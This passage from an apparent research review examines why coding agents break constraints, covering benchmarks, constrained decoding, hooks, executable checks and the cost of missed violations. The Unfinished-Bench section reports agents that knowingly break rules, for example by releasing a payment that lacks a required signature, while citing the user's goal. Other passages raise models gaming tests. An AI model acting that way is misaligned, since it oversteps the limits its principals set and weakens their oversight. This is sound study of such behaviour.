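Huang and colleagues tested this prediction with their benchmark, Harness-IF. They built a library of 642 rules, drawing on the context files, contributor guides and tool descriptions of public projects, and wrote 60 multi-turn coding tasks. Each task comes with 25 to 35 rules, and the agent has a chance to follow or break 10 to 27 of them. Twelve models each attempted every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 rules.

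To find out what models do by default, the researchers ran the tasks on nine models with the rule withheld. They labeled a rule "against-default" if at least five models did something other than what it asks, and gave it the opposite label if at least five did what it asks anyway. One against-default rule forbids the agent from adding an extra documentation file in a task where adding one would be natural.

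| Model | All rules | Against-default rules | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
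| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

All 12 models did worse on against-default rules. The table understates the difference because about half of the verdicts in its first column are also for against-default rules. The average gap between against-default rules and all other rules is about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, kept 79% of against-default rules and about 94% of the rest.

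The labels are imperfect. The researchers observed what models do without the rule for only 44% of the verdicts on against-default rules. For most of the others, they relied on earlier judgments about what models usually do. But the gap was larger, at 11.8 points, when the analysis used only observed defaults.

The LLM judge, GPT-5.2, is a bigger source of error. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, both judges reached a clear verdict on 116 items but agreed on only 62.1% of them, not much better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised two others' by 33. A model's score on the same task also moved by 15.6 points on average across the three rounds, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst models overall. The ranking in the table is therefore unreliable, especially for neighbouring models. The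 lower scores on against-default rules don't depend on the judge, though. Among the 5,013 verdicts from fixed checks alone, every model again did worse on those rules, and the gap was 13.1 points.

Most of the failures were omissions. Of the 8,440 failures, 77.1% were of rules that require an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% were of prohibitions or upper limits. This is mostly because the tasks tested the first kind of rule more than three times as often. Models failed the first kind 23.8% of the time and the second kind 20.8% of the time, so they are only slightly more prone to leaving things out than to doing too much.

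The gap also doesn't show why a model overlooks a rule in the first place. Suppose a model overlooked one rule in five at random and followed its defaults instead. It would break the overlooked rules that went against its defaults and satisfy many of the other overlooked rules. Its scores would show a gap even though its defaults hadn't caused it to overlook anything. Defaults may therefore determine which overlooked rules get broken, while something else causes the model to overlook them.

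### Fading during a session

Long sessions may be one reason models drop constraints. If so, compliance should fall as the model does more work after reading the constraints.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* looked for this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The context file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without that instruction, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so its presence is good evidence that the agent was following the instruction. The five tasks ranged from a single web endpoint to a dashboard page with about 15 functions.

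The experiment varied four features of the context files:

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | 1, 2 and 4 | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

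File length, position, the number of files and a contradicting rule had no detectable effect. For file length and the contradicting rule, a further statistical analysis favoured no effect over a substantial one. For position and the number of files, effects of up to about 6 points remain possible. The contradiction was quite direct, since the second file had an instruction not to put any comments inside functions except documentation. The result for length is also at odds with Anthropic's advice to keep context files under 200 lines, at least for this rule.

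Compliance fell as the agent wrote more code. With each additional function, the odds of compliance (the chance of keeping the rule divided by the chance of breaking it) fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 75% compliance would be at about 63% ten functions later. The decline varied by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard task and by less than 5% when the agent reworked a sidebar, but they didn't decline overall when it built a login system.

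This pattern is tentative because the researcher noticed it while analysing the data and had not planned to test it. The researcher also did not control the order in which agents wrote functions, so later ones may differ from earlier ones in other ways. For example, compliance stayed high throughout in files that define pages and layouts, but in files that define smaller components it fell from 98% to 14% during the dashboard task. That decline within one kind of file fits the idea of fading, but on the login task compliance in the same kind of file dropped and then recovered.

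Agents also applied the rule intermittently, which doesn't look like gradual fading or simple forgetting. They omitted the comment at least once in about two thirds of the sessions with the rule, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. After that, they still added the comment to 55% of functions.

The rule also required only a fixed comment, which takes no skill to add, so the failures can't come from difficulty or misunderstanding. But the results may not carry over to a rule such as "run the full test suite before reporting". Each session also had only one prompt, while developers often send many.

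Experiments with long conversations give some support to the idea that constraints fade. Kutomanov (2026) reviews two in *Instruction Capacity*. In SEQUOR, which uses constraints from real conversations, compliance fell over 50 turns by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a constraint partway through restored compliance to its original level, but it then declined faster. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images while requirements accumulated over up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. The models could evidently follow many of the requirements they had been breaking, but failed to find them in a long conversation.

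The evidence is mixed on whether models follow coding constraints less well as a conversation goes on. *CodeIF-Bench* (2025) reports a significant decline in compliance over several rounds of coding, but it tested models that are now old. Zhong and colleagues found that models usually followed five constraints better when they received them one at a time over several turns. Those conversations were short, and each revision added only one constraint, so the models had less to keep track of.

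### Too many constraints at once

Extra constraints lower the strict rate even if each one stays as easy to follow as before. They may also make each one harder to follow.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this on 500 short Python problems. They gave each problem one to six compatible style rules and used a program to check whether the model followed them. They then tried to predict how often a model would follow every rule. For six rules, multiplying the success rates measured when each rule was given alone produced predictions that were off by 31 percentage points on average. Multiplying the rates measured with all six rules present reduced the error to 1 point. This suggests that the rules failed almost independently of one another, but at least some were much harder to follow when given with others.

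The clearest case is a limit on line length. When it was the only rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other rules, they kept it 20% and 2% of the time. The cause may be mundane, because another of the six rules requires the MIT License notice, a block of legal text that a model could easily paste in with lines that are too long.

Interference between constraints can also be small. On Zhong and colleagues' everyday tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed each constraint almost as often when given five as when given one.

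Larger numbers of rules cause more trouble. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules set things such as the number of words and paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table compares the share of Claude Sonnet 5's essays that kept every rule with the share we would expect if each rule stayed as easy as it was in the group of ten:

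| Rules | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | 75% |
| 40 | 77% | 24% |
| 80 | 60% | 0% |

When given 80 rules, none of the five models followed them all in more than 2% of essays. The added rules are easier than the original five, so the expected figures are probably too low, which would make the true shortfall even larger. But this doesn't prove that the models forgot the rules, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is difficult even for a writer who remembers them all.

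Kutomanov removed that difficulty by using meaningless text. Each rule required replacing one word with another, so following one rule could not make another harder to follow. GPT-4o mini made at least 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 rules, or about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing. Adding rules can therefore reduce compliance even when the rules don't conflict, although this result comes from a single small model from 2024.

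Real sets of rules do sometimes conflict. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew up to 20 instructions at random from a list of 22 and added them to several kinds of task. Most of the instructions concern the form of the reply, such as writing valid JSON or using no question marks. These are the average shares of instructions that models kept on coding problems:

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
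|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 78% |
| 16 | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| 20 | 45% | 44% | 34% |

The list contains 15 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. On average, a random set of 20 instructions includes about 12 of these pairs. Dropping four instructions would resolve all 15 conflicts, so a model could still follow 16 of the 20, or 80%, if the remaining instructions are compatible. Keeping the JSON instruction would mean dropping more, because it conflicts with nine others.

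Some compatible pairs of instructions also fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points, and always included a section on its assumptions, when either was the only instruction. When given the two together, it never followed both, perhaps because it wrote the assumptions as extra bullet points. But conflicts can't be the whole explanation. When the models gave general advice, GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three and still fell the furthest, from 96% with one instruction to 20% with 20.

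The checking method can hide much of this effect. In a separate test by Harada and colleagues on writing tasks with ten instructions, 21% of replies followed all ten according to fixed rules, compared with 66% according to GPT-4o.

### Finishing the task

A model can also recall a rule correctly but break it to complete its work. If this happens, pressure to finish should increase violations, even when the model has clearly read the rule.

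In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models simulated office tasks that they could not fully complete without breaking a rule. For example, an agent has to release a payment that needs two signatures but has only one. The people who could approve it are away, so the agent can obey the rule only by stopping and reporting that the work is unfinished. Many tasks also offer a tempting exception, such as an emergency option that the rules allow only in other circumstances.

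The researchers varied two things. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to. Separately, some runs put pressure on the agent to continue. In these runs, the prompt told it not to stop until the work was done, and if it stopped early, an automated message sent it back to work, up to six times. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, averaged over the models:

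| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to continue | Pressure to continue |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Pressure raised violations in both cases. Half of the additional violations came before the agent had received any of the repeated messages, so the messages were not the only cause. Their content seemed to matter, since violations barely changed when the software sent only a line saying that the message was automated, without an instruction to continue.

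Very few of these violations happened because the agent forgot the rule or never opened the file containing it. When agents were under pressure to continue, they had displayed the rule before first using a work tool in 98.3% of violations of document rules. The researchers also had an LLM judge read a sample of runs in which agents broke a rule only under pressure. In 87 of 98 such violations of document rules, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason. In one run, the agent noted that an exception applied only to resending payments the bank had returned, then used it for a payment that merely lacked a signature.

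However, where the rule appeared had a much larger effect than the pressure. Under pressure, agents broke rules in a document about five times as often as the same rules in the user's request, although finishing the task required a violation in both cases. Pressure to finish is therefore not enough to explain the results. Agents seem to treat the user's rules as part of the task, but rules from elsewhere as ones they can break to complete it.

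That distinction may matter for context files, which users often don't mention in their requests. Huang and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two sources gave an agent opposite rules about style. The agent followed rules in project files as often as those in the user's instructions and the system prompt, but usually didn't follow rules in tool descriptions and reusable skill files. An agent may therefore be more likely to follow a context file that the harness loads than a document it finds while working. But the agent could follow either style rule and still finish its task. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents almost never obeyed bans on AI contributions, which would have prevented them from finishing.

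A harder task may also reduce compliance even when it doesn't conflict with the rule. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which demanding work, such as a chain of arithmetic problems, lowered compliance with formatting rules by 2–21%. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. The drop in compliance looks more like a result of limited capacity than of a decision to put the task first.

Unfinished-Bench covers office work and leaves out the leading commercial models, so its rates may not apply to the coding agents that most developers use. Without pressure, six of the twelve models broke document rules in 50–66% of tasks, while the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Such large differences on identical tasks suggest that how a model is built or trained strongly influences whether it follows a rule that hinders its task.

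### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. For code, the reward often depends on whether the result passes its tests. If both versions pass, code that uses a forbidden library earns the same reward as code that doesn't, so this training doesn't make the model more likely to follow the ban. Zhong and colleagues argue that such rewards steer models toward an incomplete standard of good code.

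That claim is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because their benchmark compares finished models and doesn't vary how they were trained. A direct test would train some copies of a model with a reward for passing tests and others with a reward for both passing tests and keeping constraints, then compare both groups with the original. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should keep constraints less reliably than the second. If the first group also kept them less reliably than the original model, that would show that rewarding only passing tests makes a model worse at keeping constraints.

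Kutomanov reports that reinforcement learning raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions, by 6.7 points when the model was rewarded only for meeting every item on a checklist. This indirect evidence shows that rewarding compliance can improve it, but not that rewarding models for passing tests caused the original failures.

Harada and colleagues found that reasoning models followed constraints better, with o3-mini ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ahead of DeepSeek-V3. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, under which reasoning models should ignore constraints more often because they usually receive a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The companies may have rewarded instruction-following too, and reasoning itself may help. DeepSeek-R1 goes through the instructions one by one in its written reasoning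 before it answers.

### Interventions and correlations

An intervention changes the suspected cause and measures what happens to compliance. A correlation shows only that the two go together. The explanations differ in how much of each kind of evidence they have:

| Explanation | Intervention | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Default habits | None on the habits themselves; researchers withheld rules only to identify defaults | All 12 models did worse on against-default rules |
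| Fading | Repeating or replacing constraints in long conversations raised compliance | Coding agents complied less as they wrote more functions |
| Too many constraints | Adding constraints lowered compliance, even when they could not conflict | Not needed |
| Finishing the task | Pressure to continue raised violations, and so did moving the rule to a document | Agents often cited the user's goal when they broke a rule |
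| Rewards for passing tests | Rewarding compliance improved it, but this doesn't test the effect of rewarding tests | Reasoning models complied more, contrary to the simplest prediction |

The best-tested explanations are the number of constraints and the pressure to finish, but much of that evidence comes from tests on essay writing, word replacement and office work. For coding agents in real projects, the evidence on causes is still mostly correlational.

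## What makes assistants keep constraints more reliably?

Researchers have tried to improve compliance by changing the prompt, restricting what the model can write, and checking its work with ordinary software. For coding agents, the most direct evidence is for software checks, though most of that evidence comes from a single experiment.

### Examples and tests in the prompt

A developer can show a rule through examples instead of describing it. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, measured how often models pick up rules this way. They wrote requests that two rules could satisfy. For "Remove duplicates from a list," the program could keep values in the order they first appear (rule A) or sort them (rule B).

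Each prompt included three example inputs with their expected outputs. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the output for [3, 1, 3, 2], which was [3, 1, 2] in one and [1, 2, 3] in the other. A model passed only if it wrote one program for each version and each program followed its version's rule on at least 30 new inputs.

The researchers used 20 pairs of rules, covering things like ties, boundaries and rounding, with six sets of inputs for each. They ran five open models three times, without any reasoning mode, and also tested what happened when the prompt stated the rule in words:

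| Model | Rule A from tests | Rule B from tests | Rule B in words | Both rules from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 65.3% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 73.9% | 21.1% | 65.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 32.5% | 88.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.5% | 66.9% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 95.6% | 70.3% | 100% | 65.8% |

Rule A was usually the default. With no examples, the models followed it 70–89% of the time and rule B at most 25% of the time. The low scores for rule B therefore resemble the failures in Harness-IF on rules that go against a model's default. Lack of skill can't explain the two largest models' low scores, because they wrote a correct program every time the prompt stated the rule in words.

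Qwen3.8-27B followed rule B 21.1% of the time when it saw only the example inputs, and adding the outputs raised this to 70.3%. But the result depends heavily on the rule. The model succeeded every time on nine of the 20 pairs and never on three, so a different set of rules could give a quite different average.

Correct examples also helped a little on ordinary problems. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, adding the expected outputs to the prompt raised the share of correct programs by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points, but harder contest problems showed no clear gain. Wrong examples hurt much more than correct ones helped. Qwen3.8-27B solved 79.5% of the MBPP+ tasks with correct outputs in the prompt and 47.4% with incorrect ones.

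Including tests that catch more bugs in a model's prompt did not clearly prevent more bugs. Liang and colleagues chose two sets of three tests for each of 180 tasks. On average, one set caught 92.3% of a collection of faulty programs and the other 62.0%, but models shown the stronger set did at most 1.1 points better. Developers should therefore state each rule in words even when the tests cover it, and still run the tests afterwards. Formal notation may also help, as it did for the reasoning models in Query4Regex.

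### Constrained decoding

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and ordinary software picks one. Constrained decoding restricts that software to tokens that keep the text within a set of formal rules.

For example, suppose a developer wants a model to invent sample usernames that fit the rules used earlier. The automaton for those rules can screen each token:

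1. The model has written `a-`. It gives a second hyphen a probability of 60%, `b` 30% and `1` 10%.
2. The software tries each token on the automaton. A second hyphen leads to the dead end, so the software sets its probability to zero.
3. It scales up the others until they add up to 100%, which gives `b` 75% and `1` 25%.
4. It picks one of them, moves the automaton forward and asks the model for the next set of probabilities.
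5. It lets the model stop only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

For program code, a parser based on the language's grammar replaces the automaton. Some systems add a type checker, which tracks what kind of value each variable holds, such as a number or text. These systems then reject a token if no continuation could make the program satisfy the type rules.

If the rules are right and the model finishes, the output will always have the correct form, but it may still not be what the developer wanted. In Query4Regex, a grammar for the grader's notation would have made every finished answer parse, but it would not have prevented the model from writing `ab*` when the task called for `(ab)*`, because both are valid regexes.

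Constrained decoding can also push a model toward answers it would rarely have given. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, explain that the software checks whether a valid continuation exists, not how likely the model is to write it. Suppose a model starts 90% of its answers with A, of which 1% are valid, and 10% with B, of which 90% are valid. If the developer threw away the invalid answers, about 91% of the rest would start with B. Constrained decoding still starts 90% of answers with A, then forces the model into continuations to which it gave very low probabilities. But throwing answers away can be very wasteful, since only 2 of the 500 test files that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for a database program fitted the required grammar.

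The distortion is worse when the software forbids code that the programming language allows. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested a type checker for TypeScript that covers only part of the language. At the lowest randomness setting, it reduced the share of programs that passed their tests by 3 to 10 percentage points for all six models.

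In one task, Gemma-2-2B wrote a program without constraints that called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker didn't. With constraints on, the checker blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The new program had no type errors but did the wrong thing. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that this model wrote without constraints.

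Training a model to write programs that pass the checker recovered part of the score lost under constraints. On one set of problems, Qwen-2.5-32B's score with constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, compared with about 82% without constraints.

A complete grammar works much better. Biagiola and colleagues wrote one for TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and then a version that also bans the optional space before an equals sign. The table shows how often the output matched the reference answer:

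| Model | No grammar | Complete grammar | Space before `=` banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model a great deal but didn't help the largest, which rarely made syntax errors anyway. Some errors remained because the grammar can't enforce TOML's rule against defining the same key twice. Even with the complete grammar, 6.6% of Qwen-2.5-32B's files were invalid.

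The ban on one space made the largest model run out of time or tokens on nearly every task, even though the ban resembles an ordinary style rule. A developer who wants that style would probably do better to let the model write the space and then remove it with a formatting program.

### Searching for code that meets a specification

*Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) describes a method that enforces rules about what the code does as well as its form. The developer writes logical properties a function must have, for example that inserting a number into a list always gives a list that contains it. A search program then builds the function piece by piece, using a language model's token probabilities to decide which pieces to try first.

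The search program also tests unfinished functions. If the code so far returns an empty list whenever the input list is empty, then inserting 1 into an empty list already breaks the property. No later code can fix that, so the search abandons that unfinished function. When a search finds no inputs that break a finished function, a theorem prover tries to prove it correct.

The benchmark has 32 small tasks on arithmetic, lists and trees, with a limit of two minutes each. The search solved 30 when guided by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 22 without a model. The model with ordinary constrained decoding solved at most 3. The model alone solved none, but none of its 397 answers had the required format, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its ability. The theorem prover verified 17 of the 30 solutions automatically, and the researchers supplied intermediate steps for the other 13.

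Newer models gained less or nothing. Qwen3.6-27B solved 19 of the 32 tasks when it guided the search and up to 21 with ordinary constrained decoding. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved all 32 on the first attempt without search. The method handles only one function at a time, and a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down.

### Checks that run outside the model

Most software teams already use linters, and many block pull requests from merging until automated checks pass. Such checks usually cover only the finished change. In the benchmark by Truong and colleagues, about half of the violations in runs that fixed the bug happened earlier, while the agent was working. For example, some agents committed their changes without running the tests.

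Hooks can catch these violations as they happen. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, regardless of what the model writes. *YUL* (2026) describes how a hook can block an action, such as a command the agent is about to run. The model then receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try something else. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists hooks in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf and OpenHands. In OpenHands, a hook can also refuse to let the agent finish.

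Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, tested this kind of enforcement on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects. The software turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into small programs. Some intercept commands. If a rule forbids `npm run compile`, for instance, the agent that tries it gets an error message quoting the rule. Others examine the code's structure or the way its parts import one another. The agent, GPT-5.2 in the OpenCode harness, could revise its work up to five times. In a comparison condition, an LLM critic read the changes and wrote the feedback instead:

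| | Rules file only | With LLM critic | With executable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

The compliance figures overstate the benefit of the executable checks, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the result. The checks also make mistakes. When people reviewed a sample of the violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code, they confirmed 82.8%. A language model wrote the rules files from each project's documentation and settings, so the rules may have been easier to check than ones a developer would write.

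The rise in tasks solved is more convincing because the projects' own tests measured it. The rise was 13 tasks out of 300, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.031). Extra attempts alone probably don't explain it, because the agent with the critic had the same limit of five rounds and solved slightly fewer tasks than the agent with no feedback.

The critic's compliance score is doubtful. The paper reports 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations for the critic's condition, whether scored by the executable checks or by the critic. Scores from the two methods differ widely elsewhere, so one of these results may be a copying error.

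Many rules can't become reliable checks. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from developers' corrections, checks rules such as a word limit with a program and rules that need interpretation with an LLM. If it can't validate a check for a clear rule, it still shows the rule to the agent. It ignores ambiguous rules. Truong and colleagues began with 1,759 rules and ended up with 823 checks, 64% of which only approximate the original rule. But auditing one agent's run with these checks takes about a fifth of a second or less.

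Checks can also be too strict. Sharma's system applies the strictest interpretation of unclear rules, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. An agent can lose time working around the block, or fail to do something the developer would have allowed.

A hook can also repeat a rule during the session instead of blocking anything. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* recommends such reminders, along with linters and checks before merging, because compliance fell as agents wrote more functions. The study tested none of these remedies. Agents mentioned the comment rule in about 10% of the study's sessions, and in those sessions they applied it to 72% of functions, compared with 63% in the others. A model can therefore restate a rule and still break it often. Yang and colleagues also found mixed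 results when they tested reminders.

### Checking a regex one rule at a time

Executable checks are easy to write for the username pattern, because each rule is simple even though the combined regex is not. In Python, every rule fits on one line:

```python
from string import ascii_lowercase as letters, digits

checks = {
    "3 to 16 characters":   lambda s: 3 <= len(s) <= 16,
    "only a-z, 0-9 and -":  lambda s: set(s) <= set(letters + digits + "-"),
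    "starts with a letter": lambda s: s.startswith(tuple(letters)),
    "does not end in -":    lambda s: not s.endswith("-"),
    "no double hyphen":     lambda s: "--" not in s,
    "contains a digit":     lambda s: any(c in digits for c in s),
}
```

A username is valid if it passes all six. Next, the developer needs strings close to the boundary of each rule, including some that break that rule and no other:

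| Rule | Valid, but close to the boundary | Breaks only this rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 16 characters | `ab1`, `abcdefghijklmno1` | `a1`, `abcdefghijklmnop1` |
| Only a–z, 0–9 and - | `a-1` | `a_1`, `aB1`, `ab1` plus a newline |
| Starts with a letter | `a11` | `1ab`, `-a1` |
| Does not end in a hyphen | `a-1` | `a1-` |
| No double hyphen | `a-b-1` | `a--1` |
| Contains a digit | `ab0` | `abc` |

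Running the checks can confirm that the table is right, since every string in the last column must fail exactly one of them. The earlier test string "web--dev" would fail two.

A short program then runs the assistant's regex on every string and compares the results with those of the checks. If the assistant has left out the hyphen rule, the results differ on `a--1`. In Python, they also differ on `ab1` plus a newline if the pattern ends in `$` instead of `\Z`, even if it is otherwise correct.

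The program sends each failure back to the model in a message such as "The pattern accepts `a--1`, which breaks the rule 'no double hyphen'." The message should state the rule in words because Liang and colleagues found that models often miss a rule when given only examples.

After each correction, the program tests all the strings again, because a fix can break something else. For example, if the model bans any second hyphen, the pattern rejects the valid name `a-b-1`, and the next message includes that error.

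The model could also cheat by banning the exact string `a--1`. To catch this, the program can test a larger set of strings that it doesn't show to the model. A computer can almost instantly try all 3,905 strings of one to five characters made from `a`, `1`, `-`, `B` and a newline. These include `aa--1`, which would still be allowed if only `a--1` were banned.

Passing these strings doesn't prove that the regex is correct. The equivalence check can prove it, if the developer also writes each rule as a small pattern and has a library that can intersect them. Neither method helps if the checks are wrong. If the same model writes both the checks and the regex, it may misread the request the same way twice, so the developer should read the checks, which are much easier to read than the regex. Truong and colleagues also tested each of their checks on one case that follows the rule, one that breaks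 it and one where it doesn't apply.

The evidence for the whole procedure is indirect. Sharma's results suggest that exact feedback helps agents, but they don't cover regexes. Models in MultiCodeIF often failed to repair their code even after several corrections, so the program should stop after a few attempts and show the developer the string that still fails.

### When plain checks are better than a regex

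Once the six checks exist, the application can often use them instead of the regex. It can then tell a user which rule a name breaks, not only that the name doesn't match. Adding a rule takes one new line, and removing a rule can't accidentally change another. The checks also can't backtrack, so a long input can't make them catastrophically slow.

Separate checks are probably also easier for a model to write, because it doesn't have to merge the rules. gpt-oss-120b's better results with NILE are some indirect evidence for this.

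A regex is still the better choice when the text has one fixed shape, such as two capital letters followed by four digits. Some form fields and search tools accept only a regex. A developer can also combine a regex with plain checks. For the usernames, the pattern `[a-z][a-z0-9-]*`, applied to the whole string, covers the allowed characters and the first letter. Four plain checks can handle the length, the digit and the two rules about hyphens.

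## What do broken constraints cost?

How much work a broken constraint causes depends mostly on when someone finds it. Suppose a coding assistant leaves the rule against double hyphens out of the username pattern. If the developer runs the checks straight away, the fix takes one more prompt. If a colleague finds the mistake in review, the reviewer has to explain it and the developer has to return to finished work. If nobody finds it until the site is in use, people may already have registered names such as `a--1`. The team then has to correct the pattern, find those accounts, rename them and tell their owners.

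### A break-even calculation

An assistant can save time on most tasks and still lose time overall if enough violations go unnoticed. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 35 minutes with an assistant (20 for prompting and 15 for checking), but a missed violation takes another 180 minutes to repair later. If a share *p* of tasks have a missed violation, the average time with the assistant is 35 + 180*p* minutes. The developer would be faster without the assistant if *p* is above 25/180, or about 14%.

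More generally, if *H* is the time by hand, *A* the prompting time, *C* the checking time and *R* the repair time, the break-even rate is:

$$p^* = \frac{H - A - C}{R}$$

The table keeps the first two times fixed and varies the others:

| Checking time | 1-hour repair | 3-hour repair | 8-hour repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 58% | 19% | 7% |
| 15 minutes | 42% | 14% | 5% |
| 25 minutes | 25% | 8% | 3% |
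| 35 minutes | 8% | 3% | 1% |

The assistant saves time even if violations get past the checks in half of all tasks, as long as checks and repairs are quick. If both are slow, missed violations in one task in a hundred are enough to cancel the saving.

Shorter checks let more violations through, so they are not necessarily better, even though the table may seem to favour them. If a repair takes three hours, 10 extra minutes of checking save time only if they lower the escape rate by more than 10/180, or 5.6 percentage points. Automatic checks are attractive because they catch violations without taking much of the developer's time.

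The escape rate is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the share of those violations that the check misses. GPT-4o broke at least one constraint on 34% of CIFE's tasks. At that rate, a developer would have to catch about 60% of the faulty answers to keep the escape rate below 14%. However, many of those violations would take far less than three hours to repair.

The calculation also assumes that developers never break constraints themselves. If violations escaped the check in 5% of hand-written tasks too, and took as long to fix, the break-even rate would rise from 14% to 19%. The calculation leaves out the time spent fixing violations that the check catches, and including it would lower the break-even rate.

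Repair time can also vary widely around its average. A single 100-hour repair would cancel the time saved on 240 tasks, but a team that tries an assistant on a few dozen tasks could easily not encounter one.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a rough idea of how long repairs take when review catches the problem. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge:

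| Problem | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Changes that passed the tests had the last four problems about as often as changes that failed them, but four changes are too few for a firm comparison. Both projects are mature and have strict standards, so agents might do better in projects with looser standards.

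METR's staff estimated that the four changes that passed would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, or about a third of the time a maintainer took on a typical task. In the break-even example, a third of the task would be 20 minutes. Adding that to every task would cut the saving from 25 minutes to 5 and the break-even rate to under 3%. METR calls its estimates very rough, and an agent might make some of the repairs itself if someone pointed out what was missing.

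METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study in which software maintainers, rather than METR's staff, reviewed the code. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Four active maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

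The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for the reviewers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the adjustment.

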